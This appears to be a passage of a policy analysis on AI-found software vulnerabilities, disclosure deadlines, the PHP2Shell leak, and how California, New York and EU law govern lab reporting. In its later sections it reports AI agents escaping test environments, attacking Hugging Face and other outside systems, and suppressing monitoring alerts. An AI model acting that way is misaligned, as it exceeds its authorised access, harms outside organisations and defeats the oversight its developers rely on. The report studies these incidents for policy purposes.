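Human review is the hardest of these commitments to keep, because models find flaws much faster than people can check them. Anthropic states in its policy that every report "generally reflects" a finding that a human security researcher has confirmed. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic also promised that the company would make an announcement before relaxing human review.

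It is hard to tell whether Anthropic kept that promise. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by 2 November, it sent 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic's own staff may have checked many of these, and some maintainers, like Mozilla, ask for unreviewed findings. But Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show how many flaws its staff checked or how many went to maintainers who wanted them unreviewed.

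Anthropic's policy doesn't require outside reviewers, so the company followed it if its own researchers checked nearly all of these findings. Otherwise, Anthropic relaxed its review on a large scale and should have announced the change before making it.

Anthropic announced a service without human review on 8 October 2026. The announcement came too late to serve as advance notice of the direct reports, because Anthropic had already counted even more of them on 2 October, before it removed duplicates. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

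Anthropic's OSS Scanner scans open-source projects for free and sends the findings directly to their maintainers. Maintainers must apply to join, and can pause the reports or leave. They can tell Anthropic which parts to test, which inputs an attacker might control, and how the project rates severity. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This restriction is sensible because the maintainers take over the checking that Anthropic would otherwise pay for.

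The early reports seem to have been accurate. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a check of 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Security testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. One error in 97 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%, the same share of findings that outside firms rejected in Anthropic's main programme. Duplicates also take up maintainers' time without making the software safer.

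Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier. He said Anthropic's reports, including unedited output from its models, were now as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, which lets an engineer verify the flaw immediately. Maintainers of less prominent projects may find it harder to judge a report that comes without one. Anthropic warns that the scanner may overstate a flaw's severity or misidentify what a project is meant to protect against.

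OSS Scanner also changes when the public learns about a flaw. Unreviewed findings have no mandatory deadline for publication, and the shorter deadlines that begin in January 2027 will not apply to them. A deadline may start later if Anthropic has someone validate the finding and tells the maintainer. Until then, Anthropic's policy does not require anyone to publish a real flaw, even if the maintainer leaves it unfixed. The same would apply to any flaws Anthropic reports directly without human review from January 2027.

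## How long a flaw should stay private

Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines on 13 and 16 November 2026. Both had normally given maintainers 90 days. Anthropic will give 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, and Project Zero will come down to 30 days for all flaws in January 2028.

One reason Silvanovich and Anthropic both give is that AI models have made it more likely that someone else will find a flaw while it is still secret. Silvanovich adds that attackers can use these models to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Anthropic adds that models can help write the fix.

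Each claim supports a different part of the new rules, and the argument could be right about one and wrong about another. If someone else may soon find the flaw, the maintainer has to fix it quickly. If attackers can work out the flaw from its fix, there is little point in keeping the details secret for long after the fix is released. A 30-day deadline is realistic only if repair has become faster.

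### How likely someone else is to find the flaw

The 90-day custom was based on the assumption that *rediscovery*, in which someone else independently finds the same vulnerability, was rare. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares common claims about AI and software flaws with a decade of public records. Its older baseline is a 2017 estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that other people find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year.

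Another 2017 estimate was much higher. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and concluded that people independently found 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year. RAND studied flaws that someone was keeping secret for later use, while Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws that people had reported in popular software such as web browsers, where many researchers were looking.

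A yearly rate can be converted into the risk over a shorter period. If *r* is the chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year, the chance that someone finds it within *t* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*/365</sup>

At RAND's rate, the chance that nobody finds the flaw in a year is 0.943. Over 90 days it is 0.943<sup>90/365</sup>, or about 0.986, so the risk that someone finds it is about 1.4%. The table gives the risk for RAND's rate, for the upper end of the other 2017 estimate, and for a hypothetical rate of 50%.

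| Yearly rate | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 5.5% | 11% | 16% |

At RAND's rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by less than one percentage point, which is hardly worth the trouble it causes maintainers. At a rate of 50%, it reduces the risk by about ten points. The case for a shorter deadline therefore depends heavily on how far the rate has risen.

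The formula assumes that people rediscover flaws at a constant rate, but the real rate varies. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that people had rediscovered 20% of flaws in Android, Google's phone software, within 90 days, but only slightly more than 21% within 120 days. A constant rate would have given about 26% by then. People probably rediscover easy flaws early and seldom rediscover hard ones. A new model could also cause a burst of rediscovery, since many people will run it on the same popular programs in the weeks after its release.

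### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic writes that it is seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but gives no figure. Others have tested whether models can rediscover known flaws.

The largest such test comes from AISLE, the startup that reported earlier in the year that small models could recognise some of Anthropic's showcased flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 published flaws that AISLE's own AI system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl, giving each model four attempts per flaw. The best model found 65 of the flaws, and the ten together found 85. A finding counted only if it identified the same mistake in the same code with the same consequences.

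However, Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to read. These files had a median of 911 lines, whereas someone searching for an unknown flaw has to go through the whole program. The models also did much worse on software written in C, the language of OpenSSL and curl, where the median model found 31% of the flaws. And since an AI system had found all 95 flaws, the sample leaves out any that only people can find. The result shows that cheap models can often recognise a flaw when given the right files. It can't be converted into a yearly rate, which also depends on how many people search and where.

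*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a smaller test on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. With three attempts at each flaw, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result suggests that other models could find some of the same flaws even though Mythos Preview was kept from the public.

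In practice, separate teams have sometimes found the same flaw. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noted that maintainers had apparently released some fixes before Anthropic reported the flaws. In one case, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. More people are also searching for flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in the CVE catalogue in the first ten months of 2026, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. People or teams with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits.

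So rediscovery has very probably become more common, though nobody has published a yearly rate for 2026. Whether it does harm also depends on who the second finder is, since a criminal might have misused the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found without harming anyone.

Evidence that attackers are finding more of these flaws is harder to find. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large companies and organisations in Project Glasswing, mainly with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not join. The Glasswing members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The exploited share fell by about two thirds, mostly because the total grew. Mosk suggests that Mythos Preview let defenders find flaws that attackers had not yet found. If so, attackers had not caught up with defenders in finding flaws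 by mid-2026, although open-weight models have improved since.

### How quickly a fix reveals the flaw

When a maintainer fixes open-source software, anyone can compare the new code with the old, and the difference points to the mistake. The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, warned in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) that even the title of a public code change can reveal the flaw before users have a new version to install. Attackers have always been able to read such changes, but working out the flaw from them used to take skill and time.

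In demonstrations, models have shortened the work of turning public information about a flaw into an attack. According to Lbath and colleagues, Mythos Preview used public fixes to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only what was public when each release came out. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn any public clue to a flaw into an attack, so open-source projects have to fix flaws and release updates faster.

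Records of real attacks do not yet show that flaws are being exploited sooner. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Among flaws added within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The median delay before a working exploit became public was five days in 2026, compared with one or two days in the previous six years.

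In a widely quoted report, the security company Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to minus seven days in 2025. The negative average means that attacks tended to begin before the patch, so those attackers could not have learned about the flaw from it. The average had already dropped to five days by 2023, before AI models were finding flaws in real software.

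Silvanovich treats an attack immediately after a patch as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The demonstrations make this a sensible assumption for planning, but it describes what attackers could do rather than what most have done. Lbath and colleagues could not tell from the records whether defenders are coping well or attackers are not yet using these models on a large scale.

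If the assumption is right, a waiting period after a fix protects users only from attackers who have no capable model, and open-weight models are shrinking that group. This wait is also short compared with the time patches take to spread. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which a patch for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in large organisations.

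### Whether AI speeds up repair

AI systems can write good patches. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes from Defense Factory, its repair service for partners, were rolled back. But Lbath and colleagues found that few companies publish how many of their AI-written patches prove reliable. A maintainer also has to review, test and release each patch.

The best long record of repair times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. If AI had made repair much faster in general, this figure should have fallen.

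Vendors may be using all the time they are given, since the median has stayed just below the deadline for a decade. Supporters of short deadlines can fairly argue that these vendors might finish in 60 days if they had to. We can't tell from the record whether they would, because the deadline did not change.

The figures for Google's Chrome browser are more hopeful. Its developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Mosk also found that the Glasswing members took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, despite having more than twice as many to disclose. These companies are some of the richest software makers, and Anthropic chose them partly because of their importance, so their results are weak evidence of how quickly volunteers can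 fix flaws.

### Where Project Zero and Anthropic differ

After a fix, Anthropic will usually keep the full technical details private for 30 days, down from 45, while Project Zero has abolished its separate waiting period. Silvanovich objects that a guaranteed wait can create "a false sense of secrecy". People who think the flaw is still private may put off installing the patch, although attackers may already have worked out the flaw. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain why the company keeps a waiting period. The best reason is that many attackers are less capable than the ones Silvanovich describes, and a full explanation of the flaw would save them work while most users have not yet installed the patch.

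They also disagree about severity, which affects Anthropic's deadlines but not Project Zero's. Silvanovich accepts that a vendor may reasonably decide to leave some minor flaws unfixed, but regards this as a decision about users' risk that doesn't affect what attackers can discover.

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, recently went further than either. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) reported that they now want people to post flaws of low and medium severity in curl's public bug tracker straight away. The reason is that the burden of keeping a minor flaw secret outweighs the danger. Under Anthropic's policy, a minor flaw may instead stay secret for longer than a serious one, because the maintainer has less need to hurry. Both are reasonable responses to a flaw that can do little harm, but curl's approach saves the maintainers more work.

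### The vendors' objections

Project Zero asked the vendors it reports to most often what they thought of a shorter deadline. Their main worry was that an immediate change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their repair process. They also feared that a strict deadline would lead engineers to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others. Some vendors might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

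Project Zero responded by lowering its deadline in steps, which gives vendors more than a year to prepare for a 30-day deadline. Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that Anthropic's new deadline cuts the time allowed for a serious flaw by two thirds. The small open-source projects on Anthropic's list will also face a 30-day deadline a year before the large companies that deal with Project Zero. Anthropic eases this by offering extensions and sending proposed patches. Even so, a gradual schedule would have helped volunteers more than it helps companies with security departments.

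The rediscovery formula can be used to estimate the effect of the vendors' main worry, that a shorter deadline would make flaws public before they are fixed. Suppose maintainers would fix 100 flaws just before a 90-day deadline. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 50%, someone else would find about 16 of them before the fix. With a 30-day deadline that everyone meets, that number falls to five or six. But if 11 of the 100 flaws miss the shorter deadline, about 16 are again either found by someone else or made public before a fix, so the shorter deadline brings no benefit. At RAND's rate of 5.7%, a single missed deadline is enough to cancel the benefit.

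This rough comparison counts every second finder as an attacker, which makes the short deadline look better than it should. It also treats publication as purely harmful, although users who know about a flaw can sometimes protect themselves without a patch. Still, it shows that a 30-day deadline works only if nearly all maintainers can meet it. Chrome's developers might, but most of the vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records would have missed it at their usual pace.

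### The repair backlog

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports. Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

The last figure is probably too low. Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about, and some maintainers release fixes without publishing an advisory. Many of the reports were also recent, so maintainers may still have been working on them, and some unreviewed reports may be false alarms that need no fix. But 629 may be too high as a measure of users' safety, because a released fix protects only those who install it.

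Lbath and colleagues compared Anthropic's record with those of other programmes. Their split between reviewed and unreviewed reports differs slightly from Anthropic's own.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI system | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own work (within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
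| syzbot, automated reports on Linux, 2019 to 2023 (within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes differ in the software they cover and in the age and quality of their reports, so the table can't show that bulk reporting causes the low shares. But syzbot's 26% dates from before AI models were finding flaws on this scale, so maintainers were already leaving most reports unfixed when a machine sent thousands of them. OSS-Fuzz sent far more reports and most of them led to fixes, so volume alone is not the obstacle. Its tests run as part of a project's normal work, so its findings reach people who have chosen to receive them.

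The total number of reported flaws has also grown. The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A larger share of the recent entries were serious.

Shorter deadlines do nothing about the flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported. In June, Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate flaws at its pace so far, though many would turn out not to be real. Since then, the number of candidates has risen by about 15,000, and Anthropic has sent roughly 3,500 more reports. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 50%, someone else has a 29% chance of finding a flaw that sits unreported for six months. Cutting the maintainer's time from 90 days to 30 would lower the chance of rediscovery by only ten percentage points. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, reporting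 confirmed flaws faster would protect users more than shortening the deadline.

But faster reporting would add to the load on maintainers, who are already short of time. Anthropic promises to agree on "a sustainable pace" before sending many findings to one project, effectively admitting that some maintainers can't handle them all at once.

### What maintainers have asked for

Maintainers have published few direct responses to the November deadlines, so the concerns that vendors raised with Project Zero beforehand are the clearest objections on record. Some maintainers were complaining about the volume of reports in October, before either announcement. They mostly asked for less secrecy, which is almost the opposite of asking for a longer deadline.

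Bressers, who writes about open-source security, says secrecy is hard on volunteers. Someone fixing a secret flaw can't use the project's public code repository or automatic tests, or ask the usual reviewers for help. They also have to keep track of who knows what about each flaw. Large companies have teams for this and still make mistakes, whereas a volunteer might have to do it, in Bressers's words, "100 times a month". Fixing flaws still takes a lot of work, even though they have become easy to find.

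Bressers therefore recommended that other projects copy curl's policy. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux developers have taken a similar step. In the Linux documentation, the developers now ask people to treat a bug found with an AI model as already public, because someone else can probably find it the same way.

Publishing minor flaws at once would free time for the serious ones. But this requires judging severity early and correctly, and finders and maintainers often disagree about severity. Bressers called the benefits speculation and accepted that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers. Companies that use the software may also press a volunteer to fix a public flaw immediately, even a minor one.

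Some projects are coping well. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) described an engineer's scans of projects written in PHP. Nearly all the maintainers were supportive, and those who had asked for the scans offered to check the findings themselves, then handled disclosure on their own schedule. Because they had volunteered and the engineer gave them ways to reproduce the flaws, the experience was closer to OSS-Fuzz than to an unexpected batch of reports with a deadline.

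### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, which runs on the servers behind a large share of the world's websites, soon became the most prominent test of whether a serious flaw can stay secret. In autumn 2026, researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a website's server without a password. The Hacker News credited the security companies Wiz and Calif, along with OpenAI. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties had reported the same flaw within six weeks.

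The PHP developers planned to release the fixes and details on 22 October. On 20 October, someone posted anonymously about the flaws on the website Hacker News. The post soon disappeared, but screenshots had already spread. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) described how a picture of an attack tool and a short video leaked the same day. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP developers brought the release forward to 21 October.

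Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that the first attacks were attempted on 17 October, three days before the anonymous leak. Either someone had found the flaw independently or word of it had already spread privately. Widespread activity began shortly after the fixes came out, which fits Silvanovich's model of attackers, though by then anyone could also have learned from the leak where to look.

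It is unclear how many of these attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) described a worldwide rush to install the fixes, and the publicity may have helped, since few software updates get as much attention. But on 4 November, two weeks after the release, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers.

The case is good evidence for rediscovery, because several teams found the same flaw within weeks, but it is weaker evidence for a 30-day deadline. The secret got out because people talked about it, and each additional finder adds people who might talk. A shorter deadline leaves less time for leaks, but when the news got out, the PHP developers already had a release scheduled for two days later.

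A later finding supports having some deadline. According to Ferreira, the developers' own review showed that a few maintainers had known about the bug for two years. They may not have known that attackers could use it, so they didn't necessarily ignore an emergency. But a private report with no deadline can easily go unaddressed for that long.

Defenders also got poor information from the leak. Daubois wrote that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. People spreading them repeatedly recommended one setting as a fix and left out the temporary measure that would have helped. The developers could not easily correct the rumours without revealing more. A maintainer handling a serious undisclosed flaw would do well to write the emergency advice before the patch is finished, in case the flaw leaks.

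Even good advice would not have been enough for some operators. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how, on the day of the release, many of them had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to confirm it was installed. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A finder's deadline puts pressure on the maintainer, who in this case had the fix ready, but not on the operators who still had to install it.

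## What the law makes labs publish and lets them withhold

California and the European Union require AI labs by law to publish some of what they know about their models, and New York will do so from January 2027. Disclosure deadlines, by contrast, are set by whoever finds a flaw, who can also change them. All three jurisdictions let labs leave out material that would be dangerous to publish.

A *permitted redaction* is material that a lab may keep from the public but that a regulator can still see or demand. For example, if a lab's model breaks into a fully updated browser, the lab could black out the browser's name in its public report and give the complete report to a regulator, who could check that the attack was real. If nobody outside the lab can read the missing lines, the public has to trust the lab, as it did before the law.

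### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The AGORA database of AI laws has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside testers and responds to incidents. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

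California's SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could be a cyberattack by a model that no person is meaningfully supervising. An attack could meet this definition and still do far less harm than OpenAI's thresholds are meant to track.

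A company must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and a system card can serve as one. A large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require scores or the evaluators' names, so Anthropic could leave out the names of those who tested Claude Mythos Preview.

Under the law, a lab "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving Mythos Preview to selected partners probably counted, since they used it to search their own software for flaws. A research model that never leaves the lab needs no public report. The law also requires a report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. Google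 could argue that a specialised version such as 3.8 Flash Cyber isn't substantially modified, and the law may not cover a model of that size anyway.

#### Redactions and summaries

A lab may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. To withhold details of a flaw in another company's browser, the lab would have to rely on public safety, because the cybersecurity ground covers only its own. The lab must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years. It could write, for example, that it had removed two product names because the makers had not yet released patches.

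SB 53 doesn't expressly require a company to restore redacted text later. For example, naming a browser that has a flaw may be dangerous before the flaw is patched and nearly harmless a few months afterward, but the published report can still omit the name.

A lab can also avoid redactions by writing less in the first place, so the duty to explain them does little to improve a very short report. A lab has to explain why it blacked out a product's name, but it probably doesn't have to explain a vague description, because the law requires only a summary. OpenAI, for example, wrote "a widely used browser" in its card for GPT-6 Astra.

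SB 53 also does not require labs to send the state the unredacted text, and its redaction clause gives no official the right to request what was removed. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can presumably subpoena the removed material, so it still fits the definition of a permitted redaction. But nobody will look at it unless someone first suspects a problem.

California's Office of Emergency Services does automatically receive summaries of any assessments large developers make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. They may be the only regular reports on a model like the one OpenAI never meant to release, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

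#### Penalties

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include a developer failing to follow its own framework and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Whether OpenAI paused enough of its work on Astra in August is therefore a legal question as well as a question of whether it kept its promises.

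In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made a similar complaint, alleging that OpenAI had violated the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same publication duties as SB 53 and the same grounds for redaction (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

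New York will be stricter about incidents and repeat offences. Large developers will also pay for a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and will have to file a statement there naming their main owners and people the state can contact.

Under the earlier version of the RAISE Act, a developer would have had to show its unredacted safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division on request, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended redaction clause contains no such right, so an official who doubts a redaction will need some other legal power to see the redacted text.

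### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

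Under the code's safety chapter, by the time a model goes on sale, the company gives a full report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, describes its tests, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company may redact this version only if national security law requires it to.

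The company has to tell the public much less. It has to publish a summary of the report only if, and only as far as, this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The random samples could be especially useful for judging hacking tests, because transcripts can help explain a puzzling score, as Anthropic found with its Firefox test. Random selection also prevents a company from showing the AI Office only its most convincing cases.

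| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public document about a model | Summary of risk assessments and results | The same | Summary, where necessary |
| Who automatically gets the full version | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office, under the code |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company knows enough to believe it happened | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |
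| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Laws about particular flaws

Neither state's law requires a lab to report flaws it finds in other people's software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 deals with such flaws directly, but its main reporting duty applies to the company that makes the product.

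As adopted, the act imposes this duty from 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

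Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in another company's photo app. Under this rule, the app's maker has to report the flaw to the authorities only once it knows that attackers are using it. The lab may report the flaw too, but doesn't have to. A lab has to report only flaws that attackers are using in its own products, such as its desktop app. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported to maintainers are therefore mostly outside the rule, and when the public learns of them still depends on the labs' voluntary policies.

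From December 2027, the act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source library, to tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. A lab that uses a library in its desktop app will have to report flaws it finds there, but the act won't require it to report flaws in libraries it doesn't use.

The act was also written with human attackers in mind. It defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, and its preamble excludes flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. When OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, no person had told them to attack it, but they were not doing good-faith research either. The reporting duty had not yet begun in July 2026, so JFrog did not have to decide whether the flaw counted as exploited under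 the act, but the maker of the next product attacked this way might.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

State law might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Most kinds of incident it covers involve death, injury or harm the law counts as catastrophic, and the attack is not known to have caused any of these.

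The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during tests designed to produce it, but that exclusion probably wouldn't apply here, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could write exploits. However, agents can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether what these agents did counts as deception.

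If the law did apply, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it recognised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. New York's rule would have given it until 23 July. New York's deadline also starts running when a company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, which makes it a little harder to gain time by being slow to reach a conclusion. But a company that doesn't monitor its agents may not learn enough for the deadline to start.

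OpenAI told the public in a blog post on 21 July, but that doesn't count as a report to the Office of Emergency Services. The state laws don't require a lab to tell the victim, although data breach laws may. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information about them each year, starting in 2027. The confidentiality may encourage labs to report candidly, but a company could not learn from the annual summary that an AI agent had attacked its systems.

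### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on its allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

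The difference between 80 and 27 doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI hid anything serious. The other incidents may have been minor, and it isn't clear that any law required OpenAI to publish each one. But outsiders would need at least a short description of each incident to tell whether it was minor.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, according to Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These were not SB 53 reports, and a company can have lawful reasons to redact what it gives investigators. Still, the state would have to demand text redacted under SB 53 in much the same way, and the law's rule that companies keep that text for five years would help little if investigators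 then received another redacted copy.

OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. A spokesperson said in a statement that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). They pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

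The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total only $400,000, though the court could count them very differently. The orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

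Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own publications, including its admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other labs may conclude that disclosing their failures gives prosecutors evidence. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency, so disclosing less would be legally risky too. A court could make labs less worried about disclosure by distinguishing between a lab that reports a failure and one that promises a safeguard it doesn't have.

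### The European inquiries

In October 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by their agents. The attacks were the Hugging Face break-in, in OpenAI's case, and a recent Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

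Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could begin that month. Neither the questions nor an investigation would mean that the Commission had found a violation.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can argue that its agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. The Commission can reply that the evaluation became a real-world event when the agents reached another company's servers. The exclusion is also easier to apply to the unreleased research model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product.

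If OpenAI's reading is right, the EU's fuller reporting begins too late to cover some of the most dangerous tests, which labs usually run before they sell a model.

### Who can check a redaction

Readers can't tell from a redaction whether the missing text is dangerous or unconvincing. The evidence for Astra's Critical rating depends partly on how well two unnamed products were protected. If one had an unusual weakness, the rating would be less well supported, but readers of the system card would have no way to know that.

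Labs can reply that regulators and outside assessors see what the public can't. This is a fairly good answer in Europe, because the code gives the AI Office the full report without a subpoena. But the office still needs staff who can judge an exploit, and someone might steal its copy of the secret report. The answer is weak in California and New York, because no regulator automatically sees the text that labs withhold.

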